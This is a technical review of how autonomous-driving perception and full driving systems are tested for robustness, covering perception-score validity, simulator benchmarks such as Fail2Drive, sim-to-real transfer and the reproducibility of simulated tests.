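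Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between driving score and plain trajectory error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. (They report −0.36, but the ranks in their table give −0.14.) UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. One likely reason they mention is that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, and no picture of the road, can match the best models on this measure. Guessing that the driver carried on as before works well in most recorded frames. They also suggest that small deviations may compound once the model is driving.

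Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo that may reconcile some of these findings. Within one family of models, lower open-loop loss was reliably correlated with fewer closed-loop failures, but the relationship did not hold between families. Schreier and colleagues changed only the detector, which may be one reason their correlations were so high. A company improving its own perception system is in a similar position, unlike a buyer comparing complete systems from different companies.

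### Scores that take the planner or the danger into account

If some errors matter more than others, a score could give them more weight. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) does this by running a planner on the detector's output. The planner assigns a probability to each position $x$ that the car might occupy at a future time $t$. Let $P_t(x)$ be that probability when the planner receives the true objects, and $Q_t(x)$ when it receives the detected ones. Then:

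$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x P_t(x)\,\log\frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

A missed van in another lane leaves the planner's probabilities unchanged and adds nothing to PKL. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and, if the detector sees her, the planner would give a 90% probability to the car having stopped at time $t$ and 10% to its having continued. If the detector misses her and those probabilities are reversed, the miss adds 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76. But PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, so a needless stop can add as much as a failure to stop. Detecting a pedestrian who doesn't exist on an empty road could reverse the probabilities the other way and add the same 1.76.

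Schreier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that none of the task-specific measures they reviewed, including PKL, came with quantitative evidence that it tracked driving performance better than AP. They did not test PKL, but the displacement measures they did test rest on the same idea as PKL and predicted collisions clearly worse than AP.

Another approach, from *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), needs no planner. It is based on the observation that a misplaced box is most dangerous when it leaves the near side of an object uncovered. Suppose the back of a lorry is 10 m ahead, and one detector places the lorry a metre too close while another places it a metre too far away. Both detectors have the same overlap and position error, but only the second could make the car brake too late.

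Their measure, uncompromising spatial constraints (USC), multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the object's outline, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The second is a ratio that compares the true and predicted distances of the nearest point and of the outermost visible corners, and it falls below 1 only if the prediction is too far away. The box a metre too close scores 1. The box a metre too far away covers about 83% of the lorry's outline and has a distance ratio of about 0.91, so it scores 0.75.

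USC scores only the boxes that match a real object, so Liao and colleagues average it with NDS to take account of missed objects and false detections as well. NDS also penalises position errors in every direction, which limits what a detector could gain by drawing every box too large and too close. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), they give the correlations with collision rate in a closed-loop simulation, from their earlier work with an automatic emergency braking function:

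| Measure | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| AP, averaged over classes | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS and USC combined | 0.925 |

This is better validation than most such measures have, but the measure's developers did it themselves, and collisions were the only outcome they tested. A detector that makes the car brake too early and too often would do well on that test. Schreier and colleagues found that extra weight on nearby objects helped to predict collisions but not the driving score, which suggests that the choice of outcome matters. The correlation between ordinary AP and collisions also differed between the two studies, at 0.90 in one and 0.70 in the other, perhaps because emergency braking and a full planner are sensitive to different errors.

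Liao and colleagues also used the idea to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, with a loss that puts more weight on the near side of objects. They report that its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This is evidence that perception errors affect driving outcomes, although it doesn't establish which perception score predicts them best.

Other recent proposals take a similar approach. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and counts an object as missed if the detector places the object's nearest surface too far away. *EPSM* (2025) scores errors on objects and lane markings together. Its developers acknowledge that an offline measure of this kind can't guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

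Perception characteristics distance (PCD) replaces an abstract score with a range in metres. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, multiply each detection's overlap with the true object by the model's confidence, which gives a quality value $y$. They estimate how the mean and spread of $y$ change with the distance $x$, and define:

$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y_x > q) > p\}$$

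When $q$ and $p$ are both 0.5, PCD is the greatest distance at which a detection has more than a 50% chance of having a quality above 0.5. Averaging PCD over many values of $q$ and $p$ gives a single number for each model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on a track in Virginia, with a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 m. They recorded in clear daylight, and in artificial rain by day, at night, and at night under streetlights. PCD broadly agreed with the usual scores in 11 of their 16 experiments. But on the rainy night without streetlights, the detector DyHead had a higher AP for the car than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133) and a shorter average PCD (21.5 m against 37.3 m). A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop. PCD can be compared with that stopping distance and AP can't, although an average PCD is not a guaranteed range.

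PCD depends on the model's confidence, so a model that reported higher confidence for the same boxes would gain range without detecting anything better. Jiang and colleagues also compared PCD only with other perception scores, so we don't know whether it predicts collisions better than AP.

### No measurement on unfamiliar roads

These studies don't show whether better perception scores mean better driving in unfamiliar conditions, which is the evidence a robustness test needs most. Schreier and colleagues trained their detectors on CARLA drives and also tested the driving in CARLA. Wang and colleagues compared results from standard benchmark routes. Jiang and colleagues did record rain and darkness, but no system used those detections to drive. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that correlates perception scores with driving under unfamiliar weather, objects or sensor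 faults.

One paper, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), comes fairly close to testing whether a better perception score means better driving. It ran five driving models on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe noise in the camera images. Letting the models adapt to the noise as they drove raised all five driving scores, although for models with several versions the paper reports the one that drove best after adapting. The results compare driving scores with and without adaptation, so they don't show whether a perception score would have predicted the improvement.

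The correlation between perception score and driving quality could be stronger or weaker in unfamiliar conditions. It might be stronger because detectors that score almost alike on clear days can differ widely in snow, and larger differences are easier to see in the driving. It might be weaker because misses that persist for a whole drive do more damage than the same number of scattered ones, and because the planner may receive lists of objects unlike any it learned from. Differences in score will also hardly matter if every detector performs so badly in snow that the car crashes on most routes.

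A good perception score on familiar roads is an even weaker guide to driving in a new city, because the perception ranking can change, as it did for SparseBEV and BEVDet in scenes from other datasets. Even if perception scores correlated perfectly with driving in familiar conditions, a developer couldn't tell from them which of the two models to install in the new city.

A study to settle this would run many detectors in at least two driving systems on paired routes, such as those in *Fail2Drive* (2026), which match each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place. It would score the detectors' perception on a fixed set of recordings, then check whether driving also worsens most with the detectors whose scores fall most. At the speed Schreier and colleagues report, testing 16 detectors in two systems on 36 pairs of routes would take about 192 days on one graphics card, or six days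 on 32.

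## How is a whole driving system tested on unfamiliar conditions?

If a robotaxi drives well in Phoenix and badly on a snowy street in Boston, the cause may be the snow, the narrower lanes or the heavier traffic. To trace the failure to the snow, a tester has to change only the snow, which is nearly impossible on public roads but fairly easy in a simulator. There, the tester can pair each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place, or change a set number of conditions at a time and measure how much each one harms the driving.

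### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive*, published in April 2026, has 100 pairs of routes in one large town of the CARLA simulator, each matching a familiar route with an unfamiliar one. The routes average 219 metres. In one pair, a pedestrian steps into the road on the familiar route, and an animal does so at the same spot on the unfamiliar route, with the same road and traffic. If the car brakes for the pedestrian but hits the animal, the change from pedestrian to animal probably caused the failure.

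The unfamiliar routes contain 17 new classes of scenario in four categories. The right-hand column gives the average change in a combined score for the four strongest learned models:

| Category | Example | Change on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| Distractions that need no reaction | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4% |
| New reasons to brake | An animal instead of a pedestrian | −7% |
| New things to steer around | An unknown obstacle in the lane | −34% |
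| New behaviour | Waiting at a road blocked by hay bales | −54% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, the share of routes that a car completes without a violation. Teams may use pretrained models but may not train on the routes, scenario definitions or new objects. The developers tested seven learned models, three times each, plus a rule-based expert that reads the true state of the simulation:

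| Model | Input | Success, familiar (%) | Success, unfamiliar (%) | Change in success | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% | −23.1% |
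| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, in relative terms, from familiar to unfamiliar routes. The mean success rate fell from 63% to 48%. Measuring the relative drop favours weak models, as RoboBEV's resilience rate does. For example, TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but it was just 24.7 out of 100 on familiar routes. TransFuser++ led PlanT 2.0 by three points on unfamiliar routes, a difference of about three routes, which is too few to rank them.

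### Correct perception, wrong plan

PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, so its failures can't come from a camera missing something. Its score still fell more than any other model's. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, its combined score fell by 69.5%. When the developers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its score went from 100 to 0. The model had apparently learned to change lanes for cones without learning a general rule about occupied road.

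TransFuser++ also produces a list of detected objects alongside its driving commands, which helps to show whether an error began in detection or planning. On one blocked road, it correctly recognised a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed into it. When there were unknown obstacles in the lane, it failed at detection, drawing no box around an obstacle that was plain in the lidar data. It also misjudged the orientation of badly parked cars, but still sometimes drove around them safely.

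So a better detector would prevent some of these collisions but not others. A perception test would have marked the blocked road as a success and the parked cars as errors, even though the car failed at the blocked road and had no trouble with the parked cars.

The new scenarios weren't unfamiliar to the expert, because the developers had extended it to handle them. Its loss of only 1.7% therefore isn't evidence that written rules cope with novelty better than learned models do. It does show that a car with full information can complete nearly all the routes, so the learned models weren't failing impossible tests.

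The pairs are also less closely matched in the category with the largest drop. The familiar version of a blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, so the difference between the two scores includes the difficulty of stopping and waiting as well as the novelty of the hay bales. Swapping a pedestrian for an animal is a cleaner comparison, because the car should brake in both cases. Each class has only about six pairs, so a large drop, such as the fall from 100 to 0, may come from one or two layouts.

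Scores have risen since April. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports better results than SimLingo on the unfamiliar routes after further training on CARLA's standard training routes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report gains in *ROSE-Drive*. Their system adds written driving skills to an unchanged driving model, and coding agents revise those skills after studying records of the system's runs. The third round of revision used runs on Fail2Drive itself, so the scenarios were no longer unfamiliar to the system as a whole, even though no network was retrained. Its scores from before that round are better evidence, as are its results on Longest6, a set of 36 routes that the team kept out of development. One model's driving score on Longest6 rose from 25 to 36, 44 and then 52 over the three rounds, so some of the improvement carried over to other roads.

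### When pushing through scores better than stopping

A pair of routes covers only two conditions, so it can't show where between them the driving starts to fail. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) builds on Fail2Drive to find that point. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count a gap as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres. At each width, they record how often the car tries to pass and how often it gets through without contact.

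The four narrowest gaps are blocked, so the car should stop. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 of its runs there and had an average driving score of 52.2. TransFuser++, its newer version TFv6, and the rule-based expert stopped every time and scored between 37.8 and 40.6. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations, and SimLingo gained more from finishing the route than it lost for the collision. Another model, BridgeDrive, also hit the cars every time but scored 36.1, lower than the three that stopped. Fail2Drive largely avoids this problem by removing its roadblocks after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can still finish the route.

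Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of decision:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big)$$

A car that never moves scores 0.5. On the test families that include blocked variants, the expert scored 0.74 and the best learned model, TFv6, scored only 0.60. The learned models rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, even those that stopped reliably for parked cars.

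Their results also cast doubt on using an expert to decide whether a scenario is solvable. In a test where a vending machine juts into the lane, the expert hit it in every run, although measurements showed there was always room to pass. A benchmark that relied on the expert would have discarded these scenarios as impossible.

### Up to three changes at once

Driving conditions seldom change one at a time. Winter, for example, brings snow, low sun and long nights. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They train a model in one environment, such as a rural road with cars on a dry summer day, and test it in environments that differ from it in one, two or three factors.

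The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that takes recordings of real drives and shifts the images to match wherever the simulated car has moved. A run succeeds if the car drives for 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without an early end such as leaving the road. These are the average drops in success for single changes:

| Change | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
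| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

The measured drop on an urban road at night was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. If the two effects had added up, the drop would have been about 62%. Some other combinations were far worse. Going from spring to summer and from day to night caused a drop of 81.0%.

The average drops come from different groups of models, so they are unreliable for comparing combinations. Only a model trained in spring can be tested on a change from spring to summer, and the spring model was trained on just five recorded drives, compared with 14 for several summer models. The results for a single model are more convincing. One policy trained on dry rural summer days succeeded in 92.1% of runs on rural roads at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. If the losses from night and from the city simply added up, its success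 rate in the city at night would be 52.7%.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may bring out useful edges after dark. But the same policy did better in the city in rain (80.7%) than on a dry day, which street lighting doesn't explain. VISTA needs a recording of every condition, so the dry, wet and night-time tests may contain different bends and traffic. Fail2Drive rules this out by keeping the road the same within each pair.

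The reason for reporting a profile instead of one number is clearest in a comparison of two models that each learned from five drives, one in summer and one in winter snow:

| Number of changed factors | Trained in summer, success (%) | Trained in winter snow, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65.5 | 98.0 |
| Two | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Three | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| Average over all tests | 52.4 | 50.9 |

The winter model scores much higher than the summer model after one change, about the same after two and higher after three, yet its overall average is lower. This is because changes are counted from each model's own training conditions. A test on a dry autumn day is one change away for the summer model and two for the winter model, so the winter model's average includes more of the difficult tests. Someone who looked only at the overall averages in the bottom row would choose the wrong model for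 a service that expects one change at a time. Developers can also use a profile to decide what to record next, which for most of these models would be city streets and night driving.

### What each platform can show

CARLA draws its world with a game engine and VISTA bends real recordings, and neither can show every kind of novelty. The main options differ in what responds to the car and in what looks real:

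| Platform | What reacts to the car | What looks real | Main cost | Novelty it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine, such as CARLA | Traffic and every later image | Little, since artists build the scenes | Modelling new objects, then hours or days of simulated driving | Any object or event that someone can model |
| Reprojected recordings, such as VISTA | The camera's viewpoint | Nearly everything | A real drive for each condition | Conditions that someone has recorded |
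| Pseudo-simulation | Nearby vehicles, in the scoring only | The first frame, and reconstructions of the scene | One to two hours of computing per scene | Positions off the human driver's path |
| Restyled scenes, such as navdream | No image depends on the car's plan | The street layout | About 960 GPU hours for the whole set | Light, weather and camera faults |
| Test track | Everything, including tyres and brakes | Everything present on the track | Vehicles, staff and time for every run | Whatever a team can stage safely |

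Game engines offer the widest choice of events, but *LaWanle* (2026) warns that their artificial images and few scripted scenes let a model overfit to the simulator. Pseudo-simulation tries to keep real images and still test whether a car can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, first give the system a real frame and score its plan for the next four seconds. They have already rendered views of the same scene from about a dozen places where the car might be by then, up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. The system plans again from each of these views. If $s_1$ is the score of the first plan and $s_2^i$ the score from view $i$, the final score is

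$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^i, \qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between view $i$ and the point where the first plan ended. The weights $\hat w_i$ add up to one. With the standard setting of $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a view 0.1 metres from that point would get about 85% of the weight and one 0.6 metres away the other 15%. A car that drifts is therefore judged mainly on views from where it drifted to.

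This takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an ordinary eight-second simulation, and testers can run them all in parallel. For 83 planners, the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results. But those planners received the true positions of objects, so the correlation doesn't validate the rendered images. Cao and colleagues checked the images with LTF, a camera-based model that also outputs a map of the road. When rendered images replaced the real ones, the accuracy of LTF's map fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.0. With images rendered from the displaced viewpoints, the map was almost as accurate (36.9), but the planning score dropped to 44.2 because the vehicle was in an unusual position.

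Pseudo-simulation provides little evidence about how a driving system handles bad weather or failing sensors. The researchers removed scenes with water droplets or flare on the camera because these spoil the reconstruction.

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the navdream benchmark by using an image generator to repaint 2,304 real scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk and motion blur. The street layout stayed the same, so any change in a driving system's plan should come from the change in appearance. Three planners lost between 5.8% and 10.1% of their score on styles they hadn't trained on.

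The navdream test changes only the images, so the correct way to drive is the same in snow as on a dry road. The planner GTRS-Dense lost 5.9 points on progress along the route but only 1.3 on avoiding collisions. Some of the extra caution behind the lost progress would be sensible on real snow, but navdream penalizes it.

An image generator can also add new objects. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used one to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real street scenes, then tested models that explain their plans in words. The best model both recognised the hazard and planned accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. That is a difference of five scenes to three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. With so few scenes, the low rates are more informative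 than the ranking, although they may be partly due to the added hazards looking unnatural.

Newer simulators combine real appearance with full feedback. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of them (AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey), which reconstruct real scenes and render each new image from the car's current position. In the AlpaSim test, the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths, so if the car under test brakes for something unfamiliar, a vehicle behind may run into it.

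### From a simulated car to a physical one

The most direct evidence on whether simulated failures also happen to a physical car comes from *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), which drove a 1:16-scale electric car around an indoor track and its digital copy around a simulated version. The study tested three lane-keeping networks, each under 95 settings of image corruption such as blur, noise and artificial weather, for 285 comparisons in total.

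In 58% of cases, the failure was equally severe in the simulator and on the physical track. It was worse on the physical track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. The car left the physical track in 25 of the 86 settings that it had completed without error in simulation, so a clean simulated run was only moderate reassurance. The three networks ranked in the same order in both environments, so the simulator was better at ranking the networks than at predicting a particular failure.

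Deliberate attacks on the camera images, by contrast, never did more harm on the track than in the simulator, and often did less. Stocco and colleagues think the noise in real images makes attacks less effective.

The simulator was also useful for choosing which physical tests to run. If the researchers had repeated on the track only the half of the clean simulated runs in which the network was most uncertain, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures and avoided 44 of the 86 physical runs. The track had no traffic, and software added the blur and artificial weather to the camera images, so the experiment tests how well driving behaviour transfers but provides no evidence about real rain.

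There is less evidence for full-size vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving model in a learned simulator and in real cars. The rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. Because only six versions were compared, the true correlations could be as low as about 0.2 and 0.1, respectively, or as high as nearly 1. The paper also presents these two behaviours as examples. *Sim2Val* (2025) replayed events from road tests, such as junctions and bends, and also found a high correlation between simulated and real measurements. Both results are encouraging for everyday driving, but neither study reports results for unfamiliar conditions separately.

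Other real-vehicle tests leave perception out. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a full-size car on a 1.9 km route, but the car located itself by satellite and inertial navigation, so the experiment tested steering and speed control. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), many studies of driving models trained in simulators test them only in the CARLA simulator, or only with replayed recordings and scale-model vehicles.

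*Fail2Drive* argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and it does not claim that its scores predict real driving. "Necessary" is a little strong, since a model trained on real images might fail in CARLA because of the artificial graphics. But the argument is sound for the models in the benchmark, which learned to drive in CARLA.

### Swapping one module in a fixed stack

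A whole-system score is not enough on its own to compare detectors. If car A beats car B in snow, A may have the better planner. To compare detectors, researchers usually keep one driving system and replace only its perception module. Schreier and colleagues did this with 16 detectors in familiar conditions.

For unfamiliar conditions, the closest example is the navdream study. Wang and colleagues took three planners and replaced the network that turns images into features with DINOv3, which they left unchanged during training. The scores are out of 100:

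| Planner | Original network, real images | Original network, restyled images | DINOv3, real images | DINOv3, restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

The swap made little difference on real images but helped all three planners on restyled images, which is good evidence that the improvement comes from the new module. The gain ranged from 4.3 to 8.8 points, so a test with a single planner would have given a poor estimate of it.

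The planners weren't strictly fixed, though, because DINOv3 produces different features from the original networks and the team had to retrain the rest of each planner to use them. The results also depended on whether DINOv3 itself was trained. With a smaller version in LTF, the score on restyled images was 84.5 if DINOv3 stayed unchanged and 79.9 if it was trained along with the planner. That difference is larger than the gain for GTRS-Dense, and a table that listed both results as "DINOv3" would hide it.

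Comparing perception models by success rate alone can also hide differences in speed. Mallak and Maalouf fed the outputs of three foundation models into the same type of driving policy, again retraining the policy for each model. BLIP-2 had the highest average success rate in unfamiliar environments, at 88.5%, compared with 86.4% for CLIP and 84.0% for DINO. But BLIP-2 took almost 2.4 seconds to process each image, while DINO took about 0.04 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in 2.4 seconds.

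With a modular stack, a tester can switch detectors without changing the planner, because every detector supplies the same kind of object list. The planner may still be tuned to one detector's typical errors. If its developers added a wide safety margin because their old detector placed cars too far away, a more accurate detector could make the car drive too cautiously. Retraining or retuning the planner for each detector removes this bias, but the test then compares pairs of detector and planner. A careful test would report results both with the planner unchanged and with it adapted to each detector.

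The choice of planner also limits what can be learned from swapping detectors. PlanT 2.0 completes only 58% of Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes even with perfect object positions, so many of its failures would remain with any detector. The rule-based expert completes 95% with perfect information, so most failures of a car that combined it with a real detector would come from perception. The expert is therefore better for ranking detectors, provided that they can supply all the information it needs.

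## What makes a result reproducible?

On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, TransFuser++ succeeded in 61% of runs and SimLingo in 55%. Another team could check this result in three ways. It could run the same trained networks on the same routes and see whether it gets the same numbers. It could build and train both models from their published descriptions. Or it could test the models on other routes, or in another simulator, and see whether TransFuser++ still succeeds more often.

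A result that can be repeated exactly may still not hold on other data. For example, a novelty detector may give identical scores on every computer but rank differently when tested on another set of photographs. Repeating a score is fairly easy with recorded data, but in simulation even the team that published it may not get it again.

The first check also requires the network's checkpoint, the file of parameters it learned by the end of training. Training starts from random values, so a team that retrains the network from the code alone will end up with a somewhat different one. *Fail2Drive* tested five of its seven learned models with their developers' checkpoints. For TCP and UniAD it used reimplementations trained on Bench2Drive data, so a low score for either may partly reflect the reimplementation.

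### Hidden labels and submission servers

If organisers publish their test labels, anyone can recompute a score, but anyone can also adjust a method until its score is high. Many organisers therefore keep the labels private and do the scoring themselves. The three benchmarks that matter most here differ in what they hide:

| Benchmark | What a team hands in | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
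| Fishyscapes | The program, which the organisers run | Labelled validation images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Novelty scores for images the team has downloaded | All images, but labels for only 40 |
| Fail2Drive | Its own final scores | Routes, objects and scoring code |

SegmentMeIfYouCan's organisers evaluate every entry with the same code, but they can't tell whether the uploaded scores came from the method the team describes. Fishyscapes' organisers have each team's program, so they can run old methods on each new set of pasted images.

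Fail2Drive's developers ask teams to submit results by pull request, a public proposal to change a shared set of files. Anyone can see and question an entry, but the ban on training with the test routes depends on the teams' honesty. Openness also makes the test easy to adopt. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, included Fail2Drive two months after the test's release.

Even a hidden test reveals some information through its scores, because a team can upload many versions and report the best. The *Submission Policy* of ScanNet++, a benchmark of indoor 3D scans, allows each user four submissions per task, at least 24 hours apart. If the scores of equally good versions again scatter by 2 points, the best of four will look about 2 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 5 points better.

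The organisers of WildDash, a benchmark of difficult driving scenes, treat any training on its 776 test frames as cheating, even training without labels. Teams that use foundation models may be unable to guarantee that they comply.

Outsiders can't find mistakes in hidden labels. The organisers of the KITTI road benchmark corrected their labels in February 2015, recalculated the results of all methods and kept the old leaderboard available, according to cvlibs' *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*. Papers printed before then still contain the old numbers, so later methods' scores aren't comparable with them.

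A hidden test also becomes unusable when nobody runs its server. This may already have happened to the BRAVO challenge, which is missing from its workshop's 2026 call. SegmentMeIfYouCan has a website with a public leaderboard and submission instructions, but such a site can stay online after people stop processing entries. A team should send a trial entry before planning a study around the server.

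Data in a public archive are safer. Fishyscapes (2019) placed its 100 relabelled LostAndFound validation images on Zenodo, with a version number and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. The organisers of SVIRO, a benchmark of car interiors, released their test labels and now ask researchers to score themselves honestly. That keeps the test usable but removes its protection against tuning to the test data. A good compromise would be to keep the labels hidden while the evaluation server runs and archive them publicly when it closes.

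### Why a simulated drive doesn't repeat exactly

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, and in games a smooth picture matters more than an identical replay. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews why two runs of the same test can differ.

A simulated test can give different results on different computers if the physics step, the interval over which the engine calculates each movement, varies. Many games set this step to the time the previous frame took to draw, so a slower computer moves the cars in coarser steps. Testers can avoid this by using a constant step.

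Thread timing is harder to control. A simulator runs several tasks, called threads, at once, and the operating system schedules the order in which they run. The order matters because computers round their results. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. As Chance and colleagues point out, the rounding is perfectly repeatable if the order stays the same. But thread timing can change the order, and the tiny difference that results can change a car's decision when a gap in traffic is only just large enough.

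A busy processor makes such changes more likely. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) adds that some programs schedule tasks by real time instead of simulated time, so the outcome depends on the computer's speed. In robots, the running time of neural networks and message delays between components also vary, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026).

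Simulated traffic adds randomness, which testers usually try to control by fixing a seed, a starting number that should make random choices repeatable. But *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in the CARLA simulator move randomly even with the same seed. If one pedestrian is standing where another should appear, CARLA leaves the second one out, and it doesn't record how many it placed. Two runs with the same settings can therefore have different crowds without the tester noticing.

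Chance and colleagues measured the total effect at a simulated T-junction. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed paths, fixed the physics step, and repeated each test 1,000 times while other software kept the computer busy to varying degrees. The table shows the standard deviation of a road user's position across runs, at the worst moment:

| Test | All runs | Load of 75% or less, before any collision |
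|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Pedestrians only | Practically zero | Practically zero |

They had set a tolerance of 1 cm, and the tests with cars met it reliably only under the conditions in the last column. They therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. CARLA's driving score instead applies a penalty for a collision and can count the rest of the route, which adds noise. This noise probably affects robustness tests most, because cars crash more often in unfamiliar conditions.

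Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

### How often the outcome changes

A shift of a few centimetres matters only if it changes the test result. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of the tests passed in one run and failed in another, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. This rate was lower in CARLA than in BeamNG, another simulator, and lower for a modular driving system than for an end-to-end one. Tests of lane keeping alone varied least.

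Osikowicz and colleagues ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. In 40 of them (31%), the number of violations varied between runs. This count includes any change, such as running two red lights instead of one, so the share of scenarios in which a pass turned into a failure may be smaller. Some of the differences were serious. At one four-way stop, the car passed safely in one run, got stuck in another, and hit another vehicle in a third.

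In the scenario where results varied most, the car did the same thing in every run. A bug let it drive through a street barrier, and CARLA's collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions, so more careful driving software wouldn't have made the count repeatable.

MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, but those scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving model. Osikowicz and colleagues first had to correct a fault in the recommended procedure, which didn't properly reset the simulator between scenarios. The CARLA result comes from version 0.9.10.1, while Fail2Drive uses 0.9.15, which may be more reproducible.

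Amini and colleagues note that some researchers discard tests with inconsistent outcomes. This makes the remaining results look more consistent, but it removes close calls, in which a small change decides whether the car brakes in time. Reporting how often the car fails in each scenario would keep that information. Reports also need to state how many times each test was run. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they ran each test several times and kept the worst result than when they ran it once.

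Shorter tests may also make results easier to reproduce. When Valle and colleagues cut failing tests of an elevator system and a mobile robot down to the part that caused the failure, the failure often recurred more reliably. This is a reason to use short routes like Fail2Drive's, though nobody has shown the same effect for cars.

### The same road in three simulators

A result that repeats perfectly in one simulator may not hold in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran a lane-keeping model on the same 70-metre, three-curve road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

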